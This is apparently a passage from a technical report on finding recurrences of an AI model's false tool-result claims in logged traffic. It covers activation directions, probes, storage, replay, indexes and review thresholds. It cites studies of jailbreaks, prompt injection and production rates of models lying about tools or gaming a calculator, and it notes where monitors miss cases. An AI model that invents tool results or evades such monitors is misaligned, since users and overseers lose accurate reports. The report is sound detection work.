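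Real models mix topic and behaviour in a similar way. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They wanted to separate a prompt's goal, such as cheating in an exam, from its framing, such as a film script. They had GPT-4.1 write prompts, which gave them more than 86,000 pairs with the same goal but different framings, and a similar number with the same framing but different goals. They then trained a small network to split a model's activations into a goal vector and a framing vector.

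Even with this much data, the separation was partial. On Llama-3-8B, the goal accounted for 37% of the variation in the goal vector and the framing for 18%. In the framing vector, the framing accounted for 22% and the goal for 18%. The researchers didn't aim for complete separation, partly because not every goal makes sense in every framing. Similarly, the invented failure happens only where a tool might help, so part of its association with certain topics is real.

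The provider should also check that its direction isn't measuring something trivial. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used differences between average activations to find directions that distinguish testing from deployment at each of a model's 80 layers. As controls, it used classifiers based only on prompt length or special tokens, and random directions with matching statistics. In a search for invented tool results, the number of tool calls would be another useful control. If ranking by reply length finds held-out failures as well as the direction does, the provider has little reason to trust the direction.

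### Discounting directions that vary anyway

Conversations differ a lot in topic, so a large difference in topic says little about whether two of them share a failure. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. The squared distance from *x* to a centre *m* is

*D*²(*x*, *m*) = (*x* − *m*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *m*)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. If the entries vary independently, the formula divides each squared difference by that entry's variance and adds up the results.

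Suppose the variance in ordinary traffic is 16 for each topic entry and 0.25 for the failure entry. The harmless billing conversation differs from the query by 1 on the failure entry, so its squared distance is 1/0.25, or 4. The travel failure differs from the query by 4 on each of the two topic entries, so its squared distance is 16/16 + 16/16, or 2. The travel failure is now closer, although its ordinary squared distance was much larger (32 against 1).

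The same correction works for the projection:

score(*x*) = *v*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *x*

The correction turns the unbalanced direction (1, 1, −1) into (0.0625, 4, −0.0625). The harmless billing conversation then scores 0.25 and the travel failure 3.75, so the correction can make a query work even when its examples were badly balanced.

Estimating Σ takes a lot of ordinary data. For activations with 8,192 entries, Σ has about 33.6 million distinct values. If the provider takes one window from each of its 2,000 ordinary conversations, there are too few vectors for Σ to have an inverse. Taking every window helps, although windows from the same conversation are similar. A common fix is to add a small constant *λ* to every variance. Without it, a direction with a variance of 0.0001 would get a weight of 10,000, probably because of noise. With *λ* = 0.1, the weight falls to about 10.

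This rule will also exaggerate any other rare feature that the failure examples happen to include, such as an uncommon language. Ordinary traffic varies little along the directions of such features because they are rare, just as it varies little along the failure's direction.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, use two centres to detect jailbreaks while a model is replying. Their score is the distance to the harmless centre minus the distance to the harmful one:

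score(*x*) = *D*²(*x*, harmless) − *D*²(*x*, harmful)

Each centre has its own covariance matrix, and the researchers estimated these from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions. The provider can't estimate a separate matrix from 10 failures. If it uses one matrix for both centres, the squared terms in *x* cancel:

*D*²(*x*, *C*) − *D*²(*x*, *F*) = 2*v*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *x* + constant

So the two-centre score ranks conversations exactly as the corrected projection does, and the provider gains nothing by computing both.

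The experiments by Liu and colleagues also support scoring the reply as well as the prompt. Jailbreak activations often overlapped with harmless ones at the end of the prompt, and moved towards the harmful region only as the model wrote its answer. This shift happened almost at once in Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. A search that used only activations from the end of the prompt would miss many of these cases.

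### Counting nearby examples

The rules so far reduce the failures to a single centre or direction. A *k*-nearest-neighbour score keeps the labelled examples separate and looks at the *k* that are closest to *x*:

score(*x*) = failures among the *k* nearest / *k*

In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) use this score to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Their reference set contains about 20,000 malicious and 45,000 harmless examples, and they tried values of *k* from 3 to 11. The results vary widely between models.

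With 10 failures against 2,030 other examples, this score is much less useful. If *k* is 5, it can take only six values, so a huge number of the 10 million daily conversations would tie. It also transfers badly to new topics. Suppose the reference set has a billing failure, a harmless billing conversation and a harmless travel conversation. A travel failure's nearest neighbour would be the harmless travel conversation, so with *k* = 1 it would score 0. The projection found this case without any examples of travel failures.

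A contrastive score avoids ties by using the distances themselves. One simple version is

score(*x*) = distance to the *k*th nearest harmless example − distance to the *k*th nearest failure

But it doesn't solve the problem with new topics. With *k* = 1 and ordinary distance, the travel failure scores 1 − 5.66, or −4.66, while a harmless billing conversation at (4, 0, 0) scores 0 − 1, or −1. Neighbour methods therefore seem better suited to a later stage, when the provider has confirmed failures in most of the topics where they occur. They do let the provider add an example without recalculating anything else, and a reviewer can see which past case led to the match.

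### Averaging over layers

Any of these scores can be computed at several layers and averaged:

score(*x*) = (score at layer 1 + … + score at layer *n*) / *n*

The provider can choose any *n* layers to average over, not just the first *n*. Averaging helps most when different layers make different mistakes. It also reduces ties in a neighbour count, since 16 layers with *k* = 5 allow 81 values instead of six. But neighbouring layers have very similar activations, so averaging 16 layers helps much less than averaging 16 independent scores would. If the failure is visible at only three layers out of 40, averaging over all 40 will mostly obscure it.

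Azov and colleagues averaged over one continuous range of layers, and the best range depended on the model. For text, it was the first half of Gemma-3's layers but the second half of SmolVLM2's. They chose these ranges using more than 20,000 labelled validation examples, which a provider won't have after an incident. Farzam and colleagues found that goal and framing were clearest at different layers, so a layer that represents the topic well may represent the failure poorly. With 10 examples, the provider should use other layers alongside layer 40 only if they improve the ranking on held-out tools.

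Projections and Mahalanobis distances can have very different scales at different layers. The provider should therefore standardise each layer's scores before averaging, by subtracting the mean score of the ordinary conversations and dividing by the standard deviation. Otherwise the layer with the largest numbers will determine the ranking.

### One centre or several

A single centre or direction is enough if failures of different kinds differ from their counterexamples in roughly the same way. If false reports about parcels and false reports about blood tests have little in common in their activations, an average of the two may represent neither. In the worst case, the differences point in opposite directions and cancel out.

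*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that failures can be scattered. The researchers plotted seven families of jailbreak, including role-play, coded messages and requests in other languages, alongside several sets of harmless prompts. For each prompt, they took the update that the 12th layer of Llama-3.1-8B added at the latest token, averaged it over up to eight steps of the reply, and reduced the result to a few dimensions for plotting. The families lay in several regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts, including ones that merely look dangerous. No single region contained all the jailbreaks and excluded the harmless prompts.

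This suggests that a search using one centre for "jailbreaks" could place it far from some families and close to harmless traffic. But Dang and colleagues treat the plots as qualitative, and say that they don't settle whether the full activations share a common direction. The plots could miss such a direction because one of the two plotting methods, principal component analysis, keeps the directions with the most variance. Reducing the billing example to two dimensions this way would keep the two topics and drop the failure. The failures would then look scattered and mixed with harmless conversations, even though (0, 1, 0) separates them perfectly. The plots also show only one layer's update, while the provider is searching the whole residual stream.

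The angles between directions also don't reliably predict how much training on one kind of conversation helps with others. Checkervarty computed an average direction for each kind of conversation within three concepts. The angles between these directions were about equally close to 90 degrees in all three concepts, but the concepts differed greatly in how much such training helped.

It is more reliable to run the held-out test of the query four times, leaving out a different tool each time. If the left-out failures rank above their counterexamples every time, one direction is probably enough. If blood-test failures rank well only when the query includes blood-test examples, they need their own query. The provider can then run several queries and keep the highest score:

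score(*x*) = max(score from query 1, …, score from query *n*)

It should standardise these scores too, since some queries will give higher scores to everything. More queries also produce more false positives. If each of four queries flags 0.1% of the day's 10 million conversations, together they could flag up to 40,000 instead of 10,000. Splitting 10 failures between four tools also leaves only two or three for each query, so each direction will be noisy. It seems better to start with one query and split it only where the test fails.

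### When to train a probe

As reviewers confirm more matches, the provider can replace the fixed rule with a trained probe. The simplest kind computes

probability of failure = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. This is still a projection onto a direction. The difference is that training chooses *w* and *b* to classify the labelled examples as well as possible, whereas the earlier rule simply sets the direction to *F* − *C*.

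A probe's main benefit is that it can make better use of rejected matches. Suppose a reviewer rejects a high-ranking conversation because the tool result did arrive. Adding that conversation to the 30 counterexamples moves their average only 1/31 of the way toward it. Training a probe gives much more weight to such a mistake and can adjust the direction to correct it. Some probes can also learn which tokens matter instead of relying on a fixed window.

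With very few failures, though, a probe can easily look better than it is. The provider has 2,040 labelled conversations, and each activation has 8,192 entries. With one window per conversation, a linear probe could fit almost any labelling perfectly, even a random one, so its accuracy on the training examples doesn't show whether it can detect failures. Training also needs to weight the classes, or the probe could score well by labelling every conversation harmless. For the 10 failures to count as much as the 2,030 other conversations, each failure needs 203 times the weight of each other conversation. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that weighting worked better than changing how often each class was sampled.

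The number of failures needed to make a probe worthwhile varies. In the spam experiments by Tyagi and Heimersheim, larger models tended to need fewer positive examples, though not consistently. Checkervarty's probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies performed close to their best with 80 synthetic examples, half of them positive. The probes for instruction-following needed 350 or more.

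Checkervarty also gives a rough way to estimate the need for a new concept. Let *K* be the number of kinds of conversation, and *T* the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. The number of examples needed for a single kind is then multiplied by

*R* = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

If one kind fully covers the others, *T* and *R* are both 1. If one kind doesn't help with the others, *T* is 0.5 and *R* equals *K*. With four tools and *T* = 0.8, the multiplier *R* is 2.2. A single kind typically needed 7 to 17 examples to achieve half of the possible improvement, so the provider would need about 15 to 37, counting both failures and counterexamples. On real data, the formula's multiplier was within a factor of two of the measured one for 12 of 14 test sets. The formula is accurate enough for planning, but a probe that achieves half of the possible improvement may still be poor.

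Real examples from the service are especially valuable. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations, then on examples from the setting where the probes would be used. As few as 32 of these examples, half of them high-stakes, improved performance. Starting with synthetic data still helped when they had 256 real examples. A probe that averages over tokens did best with small training sets, while probes that learn which tokens to weight needed more data.

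For the invented failure, it is reasonable to try a probe once reviewers have confirmed about 40 cases across all four tools. With 100 recurrences a day, this could take only a day or two if the first search works well. The provider should test the probe on tools left out of training and switch to it only if it beats the corrected projection there. If it doesn't, the provider probably needs failures from more tools, not just from more parcels.

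The biggest drawback of switching to a probe is that its training examples come from the earlier search. If that search found only failures resembling the original parcel case, the probe may become very good at finding more of them but still miss other kinds. Including failures found through user complaints or random samples would reduce this bias. A probe's score also doesn't show a reviewer a similar past case, although the provider can look up the nearest confirmed failure separately.

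Retraining the probe also changes which conversations rank highly, so a fall in the number of matches might come from the new probe and not from a fix to the assistant. To compare failure rates before and after a fix, the provider should score both periods with the same version of the probe, although this may still mislead if the fix changed the model itself.

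## Storing or recomputing activations, and what each costs

Every ranking rule needs activations for the logged conversations, but ordinary logs contain only text, because serving software discards activations soon after using them. The provider could store activations as it serves traffic, or keep only the text and run it through the model again after an incident. A third option is to score each conversation with a probe as it is served and keep only the score.

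Scores take almost no space to store, but the provider can't use them to search for a failure nobody had thought of when the traffic was logged. For example, a score for harmful requests doesn't help find invented tool results. The provider can add a new probe after the incident, but it will cover only later traffic. With stored activations, the provider can search past traffic for a new kind of failure if the activations come from a useful layer and useful tokens. Replay is the most flexible option because the provider can choose the layer, tokens and pooling afterwards, but it requires the full text, which the provider may not be allowed to keep under retention rules.

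### How much space activations take

At 16 bits per number, one activation of 8,192 numbers takes 16,384 bytes. The invented service handles 20 billion tokens a day, so a single layer produces

2 × 10¹⁰ tokens × 16,384 bytes ≈ 328 TB a day

Activations from all 80 layers would take up about 26,000 TB, or about 325 TB per layer. The text takes up 80 GB at roughly four bytes per token, so one layer's activations need about 4,000 times as much space as the text.

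Pooling and compression greatly reduce the storage needed. The table assumes that the assistant wrote half of each conversation, which gives 100 non-overlapping windows of 10 tokens. Each 64-byte code is a compressed approximation of a vector.

| What the provider keeps, at one layer | One day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 328 TB | 9,830 TB |
| Every window the assistant wrote | 16.4 TB | 492 TB |
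| One pooled vector per conversation | 164 GB | 4.9 TB |
| A 64-byte code per window | 64 GB | 1.9 TB |
| A 64-byte code per conversation | 0.64 GB | 19.2 GB |

Storing one average vector per conversation is probably useless for this failure, because a false claim of 10 tokens barely affects an average over 2,000. Storing one average per window of tokens is a better compromise, though a false claim may fall across the boundary between two windows. Overlapping the windows by half would fix this but double the storage.

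### Recording activations while serving

Several groups have published software for this, most of it built on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. vLLM processes tokens from many requests in one batch, and the batch changes at every step, so it is hard to tell which request an activation belongs to. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library that uses the scheduler's records to work out the request and token position for each row of the batch. In vLLM's version of the Llama models, the first value a layer returns is only its latest update, so the library also has to add the running total to get the residual stream.

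Copying the data off the GPU (the processor that runs the model) can also slow the service. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies activations into a reserved area of GPU memory and moves them to the host computer while the model keeps running. The tests covered three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and recorded every layer's hidden state and two final outputs. The system added 1.0% to 3.3% to the time for a batch job, compared with 20% to 43% for the best alternative. In live serving, the overhead averaged about 6%. Writing the results to a database on disk added another 4.9% in a separate test of 640 requests, but that test was too small to show what weeks of continuous storage would involve.

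The connection between the GPU and its host caps how fast activations can be copied off the GPU. When Yu and colleagues recorded 325 points in the model, including its attention patterns, processing took roughly seven to eight times as long as normal. The invented service is unlikely to have this problem with one layer, because 328 TB a day is only 3.8 GB a second across all of its GPUs, but storing that much data is harder.

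Yu and colleagues found that an earlier version of vLLM Hook, an IBM plug-in, made users wait 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at one request a second. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a redesign that keeps vLLM's main GPU optimisations. They call its overhead small but don't give a figure. Each model needs its own configuration file, which specifies the layers and token positions to record.

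If recording falls behind, the software must either slow the service or lose data. Khatri tested both options on a laptop, running GPT-2 with a deliberately slow probe. When the software was allowed to drop data, the probe missed about half of 1,008 activations. Slowing the service instead prevented any loss but cut throughput by 53%. Khatri hasn't yet measured the library's overhead on GPUs.

Lost data is a bigger problem for a later search than for live monitoring, because the provider might mistake an unrecorded conversation for a harmless one. The gaps may not be random, since software drops the most data when the service is busy, and tool calls may also time out more often then. The provider should log which conversations it failed to record so that it can replay them.

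Scoring on the GPU avoids most of the copying. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) ran nine interpretability methods inside vLLM, most of them on four models, with an average throughput loss of 1.84%. A probe that read a single layer had some of the lowest overhead, and such scores typically take up a few bytes per request. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had more overhead, increasing the time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1% at one layer and by 13.5% to 42.8% at five. For the invented service, it seems better to compute SAE features only for conversations that a first search has selected.

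Blum and colleagues cite Google's misuse probes in Gemini and Anthropic's tests of probe-based classifiers on production traffic, so providers already read activations in live systems. But no published account seems to describe a provider storing activations for all its traffic so that it can search them later.

### Replaying the text

An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so a single pass over the stored prompt and reply recovers the activations at every position, even though the model originally wrote its reply one token at a time. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used this approach to predict whether a model would call a tool, first collecting the model's written reasoning and then running the finished text through the model to extract its hidden states.

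vLLM now has a built-in way to do this, and vLLM's documentation lists offline analysis of model internals as one of its uses. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that it saves activations only for the prompt. The provider therefore submits the whole stored conversation as a prompt and asks for one new token. Four layers of a small model already produce 268 MB for a text of about 8,000 tokens, so the provider should score each window immediately and discard the activations. Otherwise it will have to store the same 328 TB after all.

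Suppose the invented model uses 70 billion parameters for each token. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition, so a day of logs requires

2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 2.8 × 10²¹ operations

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 GPU, this takes 7 million seconds, or about 1,940 GPU-hours. A hundred GPUs would finish in 19 hours.

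The sum leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones in the attention step. That work adds only about 2% for a conversation of 2,000 tokens, but for an agent session of 200,000 tokens it would be nearly twice as much as all the other work combined. Exporting activations also takes time. Yu and colleagues measured an overhead of 13% to 32% with a small set of recording points, in tests that only processed prompts, as replay does.

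Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised price of $3.92 an hour for an H100 in November 2026, so replaying one day would cost about $7,600. Buyers often pay less than the advertised price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 in mid-October, when the median advertised rate was $3.53. At $2.74, the day would cost about $5,300. Replay can also stop and restart, so it suits interruptible GPUs, which Sarı found to be about 46% cheaper for the group of GPU models that includes the H100.

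The provider can reduce the cost further in several ways:

| What the provider replays | GPU-hours | Cost at $3.92 an hour | Failures within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole day | 1,940 | $7,600 | 100 |
| The whole day, stopping after layer 40 | 970 | $3,800 | 100 |
| A random 10% of conversations | 194 | $760 | about 10 |
| Only conversations with a failed tool call | 39 | $150 | 80 |

Stopping after layer 40 halves the computation because later layers can't affect the activations the query uses. vLLM's built-in method runs the whole model, so stopping early would take some engineering. Processing only a sample of the logs saves money but misses recurrences of the failure in the same proportion.

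The last row assumes that 2% of conversations contain a failed tool call and that 80 of the 100 failures are among them. In the other 20, the assistant never called a tool, so this filter would remove them before the search began, and no later ranking could recover them. A broader filter could keep every reply in which the assistant claims to report a tool result. It would take more compute to replay these conversations, but the filter would probably lose fewer failures.

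A provider that investigates something every week has a decent case for storing windows, leaving privacy aside, but one that expects only one or two investigations a year should probably replay the logs instead. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing 30 days of activations for every token would cost about $197,000 a month, as much as replaying 26 days of logs in full. Storing only windows would cost about $9,800 a month, a little more than replaying one day of logs.

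### Searching a billion vectors

With 100 windows per conversation, the service produces a billion vectors a day. The simplest search compares the query with every vector. The arithmetic takes a GPU less than a second, but reading the 16.4 TB of vectors from a drive at 5 GB a second takes 55 minutes. Ten drives in parallel would reduce that to under six minutes.

Comparing the query directly with every stored activation is acceptable after an incident. *Guidelines to choose an index*, a page from the documentation of Meta's search library Faiss, recommends direct comparison for as many as 1,000 to 10,000 searches, because building an index would take more time than it saved. An investigator may need only a few dozen searches. An index becomes useful if the provider searches the same logs for many different failures, or wants quick results while refining a query.

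Approximate nearest-neighbour indexes save time by examining only some of the vectors or by comparing compressed copies. They can handle most of the ranking rules that use averages, because those rules rank activations by their dot product with one fixed vector. For the corrected projection, that vector is Σ⁻¹*v*. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes how to convert between similarity measures by transforming the vectors beforehand.

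**Graph search.** An index of this kind links each stored vector to some of its near neighbours, then follows the links towards the query. The best-known version comes from Malkov and Yashunin (2016), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World*, graphs, usually shortened to HNSW. It has several levels. Every vector is in the bottom level, and each higher level contains a smaller random selection with longer links. A search goes as follows:

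1. Start at a fixed vector in the top level.
2. Move to whichever linked vector is closest to the query, and repeat until no link leads closer.
3. Drop down a level and continue from the same vector.
4. In the bottom level, keep a list of the best vectors found so far, and follow the links from the closest one not yet explored.
5. Stop when the closest unexplored vector is further from the query than the worst one on the list.

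A longer list makes the search slower but less likely to miss a neighbour. The index needs space for its links as well as the vectors.

Published results are good at this scale. The usual measure is Recall@*k*, the share of the true *k* nearest neighbours that the search returns. On a billion image vectors, *ANNLib* (2026) reports recall of up to 98.8%, compared with 97.6% for a rival library. Its HNSW index handled 1.6 to 1.9 times as many searches per second as the rival's. *Scalable Disk-Based Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search with Page-Aligned Graph* (2025) describes an index that keeps much of its data on disk. On 100 million vectors, with memory for about 30% of them, it answered queries in 54.7% less time than the next-best system at a Recall@10 of 90%.

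These figures may be optimistic for activations. The billion image vectors have 96 numbers each, while the invented model's activations have 8,192. Douze and colleagues also drew their test queries from the same distribution as the stored vectors, but a direction such as *F* − *C* is a difference between averages and may not resemble any stored activation. A search through a graph that connects similar conversations might therefore miss the ones that score highest on that direction.

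**Product quantisation** shrinks the vectors so that the search has less data to read. To make a 64-byte code, it splits a vector's 8,192 numbers into 64 pieces of 128. For each piece, it learns 256 typical patterns from a sample of activations. It then replaces each piece with the index of the closest pattern, which takes one byte. The code is 256 times smaller than the original vector, so a day's billion windows take up 64 GB, which fits in one server's memory.

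To search, the software multiplies each piece of the query by that piece's 256 patterns and saves the 16,384 results in a table. It can then score any stored vector by looking up 64 numbers and adding them. Many systems also group the vectors into clusters and search only the clusters nearest the query.

Compression could easily erase the difference between a failure and a harmless conversation. In the earlier three-entry example, a billing failure was at (4, 1, 0) and a harmless billing conversation at (4, 0, 0). If the first two entries are compressed as one piece whose typical patterns are (4, 0) and (0, 0), both conversations get the pattern (4, 0), and no query can distinguish them. Real codes have more patterns, but they are trained to keep the total error small, so they tend to preserve whatever varies most, and topic varies a lot. Clusters may also follow topic, and then searching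 only a few of them would miss failures in other topics. Rescaling the activations by their variance before compressing them should help, but it would also amplify noise.

Codes are therefore safer as a first filter than as the final ranking. If they reduced a day's logs to the 100,000 best-matching conversations, replaying those would take 19 GPU-hours and cost about $76. Thirty days would cost about $2,300, compared with $229,000 for replaying everything. But the provider should first check that known failures from several tools can still be detected after compression.

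### A missed neighbour and a missed recurrence

An index can have excellent recall while investigators find few recurrences, because recall@*k* measures only whether the index returned what an exact search would have. Douze and colleagues note that the final accuracy depends on both the index and how well the distance measure fits the task.

Suppose an exact search puts 60 of the day's 100 recurrences in its top 10,000 conversations. An index that returns 95% of that list would find about 57 of them, if its misses are random. Raising the index's recall to 99% would recover only two or three more. The provider would do better to improve the query, because it misses 40 recurrences even with an exact search.

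Dimitropoulos (2026), in *ANN Search*, argues that people worry too much about Recall@*k*. In tests on four sets of labelled images, Recall@100 could fall to 40% while the share of results with the right label hardly changed. The search missed many of the true nearest neighbours, but the images it returned instead were nearly as close and usually showed the same kind of thing.

That reassurance doesn't apply to rare failures. Each image collection has only ten classes, so if a search misses one image, it can return many others of the same class instead. In the invented service, almost everything near a missed recurrence may be harmless. The image tests also measured whether the returned results were right, but an investigator wants to find every affected user.

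### New versions, retired models and incomplete logs

A stored activation can be compared only with activations from the same model. If the provider trains a new model from scratch, the 500th number in the new model's activations has no particular relation to the 500th number in the old model's, so comparing the two models' vectors is meaningless even if both have 8,192 entries. A smaller update may leave the directions mostly intact, but the provider has to test this. Khatri lists new checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and new prompt templates among the changes that can make a probe less accurate.

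The provider should therefore label every stored vector with the exact model version and search each version with its own query. It could build the new version's query by running the 10 confirmed conversations through that version. But a model's activations may differ between reading a false reply and writing one, so it would be better to force tool calls to time out on the new version and collect the false replies it writes.

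Replay requires the old model's weights and serving software that can still run them. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits per parameter, take up 140 GB, less than one day of pooled vectors. A company that rents a model from another firm usually can't access its weights or activations, so it can neither store nor recompute the activations.

Even with the right model, replay needs the exact text that the model received. Schmitt-Ulms points out that a hidden state is valid only for the tokens that came before it. The log must therefore include the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the tool results, any reasoning that was still in the context, and the markers that separate turns. If the log left out error messages to save space, the replayed parcel conversation would contain no timeout, and its activations might look quite different at the moment of the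 false claim. Storing the tokens themselves is also safer, because splitting the text into tokens again can produce a different sequence.

To recompute activations, the provider needs to know the numerical precision, any add-on weights, and any changes made to the activations during serving. It doesn't need the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, because the log already contains those words.

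Different serving programs normally produce slightly different numbers. Khatri's library has a test that runs two tiny models in two programs and requires their activations to match within 0.1%. Reading the wrong value inside a layer produces an error about as large as the activation itself, so the test easily catches that mistake. The invented provider could store the original activations for a few hundred conversations and regularly replay those conversations. If the new activations stopped matching the stored ones, it would know that something was missing from its logs or had changed in its software.

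A separate reader model would avoid most of these version problems, as long as the provider never changes the reader, but it would still need complete logs. A reader with 8 billion parameters would take about 220 GPU-hours, or roughly $870, to process each day of logs.

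## Setting the threshold: recall and false positives

Once the conversations are ranked, the provider has to decide how far down the list reviewers should read. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of the recurrences of the invented failure and flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. The day's 10 million conversations contain 100 recurrences, so the search returns 80 of them, along with

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

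harmless conversations. The precision is 80/10,080, or 0.8%. At three minutes per conversation, reviewers would need about 500 hours to read one day's flags.

At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the same search would return about 50,000 harmless conversations, and only one flag in 626 would be a real recurrence. For half the flags to be real, the search could return only 80 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of about 8 in a million. Better recall would hardly help, since finding all 100 recurrences at a 0.1% false positive rate would raise precision only to 1.0%. Halving that rate while still finding 80 recurrences would raise precision to 1.6%.

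### Failure rates in production

Precision is much higher when the failure is common. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved in ChatGPT traffic. The table applies the same 80% recall and 0.1% false positive rate to some of their categories, treating each assistant turn as a separate item to flag.

| Failure | Rate per 100,000 | Share of flags that are real | False positive rate at which half would be real |
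|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts that the model's own reasoning marks as untrue | 322.3 | 72% | 0.26% |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 62% | 0.17% |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 22% | 0.028% |
| Extremist content | 4.6 | 3.5% | 0.0037% |
| Remarking that it is being evaluated | 2.2 | 1.7% | 0.0018% |
| The invented failure | 1.0 | 0.8% | 0.0008% |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. Like the invented failure, it is a narrow fault involving tools, but it is 35 times as common.

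The provider usually won't know the base rate in advance, and a guess can be far off. Williams and colleagues forecast the rate of calculator hacking by having GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from an earlier model's deployment. Their forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, about a twentieth of the real rate. Someone relying on it would have expected 1.3% of flags to be real, when the true figure was 22%. Rates also vary during a single model's deployment. For the median category, they varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

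The lowest rates in the table are probably the least reliable. If the grading model mistakenly flagged one harmless turn in 100,000, those errors would account for nearly half of the rate of 2.2 per 100,000. The study also excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so a provider with different customers may see quite different rates.

### Reviewing to a budget

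A score such as *v* · *x* has no natural cut-off between failures and harmless conversations, and a slight change in traffic can sharply change the number of conversations above a fixed score. If the scores of harmless conversations follow a bell curve, a threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the mean flags 0.1% of them. If every score then rises by half a standard deviation, perhaps because users start asking about a new product, the same threshold flags 0.48%. With 10 million harmless conversations a day, false positives rise from 10,000 to 48,000, even though the ranking is the same.

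A fixed review budget avoids this problem. If reviewers can read 1,000 conversations, the provider gives them the 1,000 with the highest scores. The false positive rate then can't exceed 0.01% however much the scores shift, although recall can still vary.

The right budget depends on how quickly recurrences thin out further down the list. With made-up figures, the trade-off might look like this:

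| Conversations read | Recurrences found | Reading time | Extra time per extra recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 5 hours | 12 minutes |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 80 | 500 hours | 15 hours |

Spending 15 hours to find one more affected user might be worthwhile for invented blood-test results, but probably not for parcels.

The budget shouldn't be a hard limit. If a faulty update caused 5,000 failures in a day, all of the top 1,000 conversations might be real cases, and reviewers should keep reading past that point. A fixed budget can also skew comparisons over time, because the top 1,000 is twice as large a share of traffic on a day with 5 million conversations as on a day with 10 million. To check whether a fix worked, the provider should read the same share of traffic before and after it, or return to a fixed score threshold if it has good reason to think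 the scores haven't shifted.

Splitting the budget can also make sense, for example by giving each of the four tools 250 conversations. Otherwise, a tool whose harmless conversations score highly could fill the whole list.

### Measuring the error rates

The false positive rate is easy to measure after a full search because nearly all conversations are harmless, so the rate is almost exactly the share of conversations above the threshold. If a threshold flags 12,000 of the day's 10 million conversations, the false positive rate is 0.12%, even if all 100 recurrences are among those flagged.

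The provider may want an estimate before it pays to replay a whole day of logs. In that case, the size of its sample limits how low a rate it can confirm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of harmless examples, *m*, needed to set a threshold whose false positive rate is at most *α*, with a chance *δ* of being wrong:

*m* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *α*)

Supporting a false positive limit of 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 examples. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 2,995, and a limit of 8 in a million requires about 374,000. The provider's 2,000 ordinary conversations could support a limit of 0.15% at best, but the query may already depend on them, so the provider should use fresh ones. The examples must also be independent, so 3,000 conversations with the same customer count as fewer than 3,000 examples.

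Recall is much harder to measure because there are few confirmed failures. If the search finds 8 of 10 held-out failures, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 44% to 97%. This estimate covers only the kinds of failure the provider already knows about. To estimate how many others the search missed, the provider has to separately check conversations below the threshold.

The provider should measure both rates per conversation rather than per window. If a harmless conversation has *n* windows, and each has an independent chance *p* of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one does is

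1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To keep the chance of a false alarm at 0.1% for a conversation with 100 windows, the false positive rate per window must be about 0.001%. At that threshold, an agent session with 10,000 windows would have a 9.5% chance of a false alarm if windows were independent. Neighbouring windows are similar, so the real figure is probably lower, but long sessions could still fill most of the results. Ranking conversations only against others of similar length would prevent this.

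A good AUROC doesn't guarantee useful recall at such low false positive rates. If the scores for failures and harmless conversations followed bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of failures at a 0.1% false positive rate would take an AUROC of about 0.997. At a rate of 8 in a million, it would take about 0.9999. With real scores, recall may be lower than these curves suggest. Zhang and colleagues' probe on agent transcripts, for example, ranked sessions well but missed most of the falsified ones at a 1% false positive rate.

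Gao found an even wider gap with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which a tool result contains a planted instruction. The monitors read a Qwen2.5-7B agent's activations just after it received the tool result and predicted whether it would carry out the instruction. The agent attempted each task ten times. One monitor ranked the individual attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.922. But when its threshold allowed false alarms on up to 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed at least once.

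### Nearest-neighbour detection with a strict limit

The closest direct evidence on thresholds for activation search comes from the *k*-nearest-neighbour detector that Azov and colleagues built for jailbreaks and prompt injections. It uses only the activations at the last token of an input, before the model replies. They tested it on small versions of Gemma-3, Phi-3.5 and SmolVLM2, and on a small Gemma-4 model that they had not used to choose the number of neighbours or the layers.

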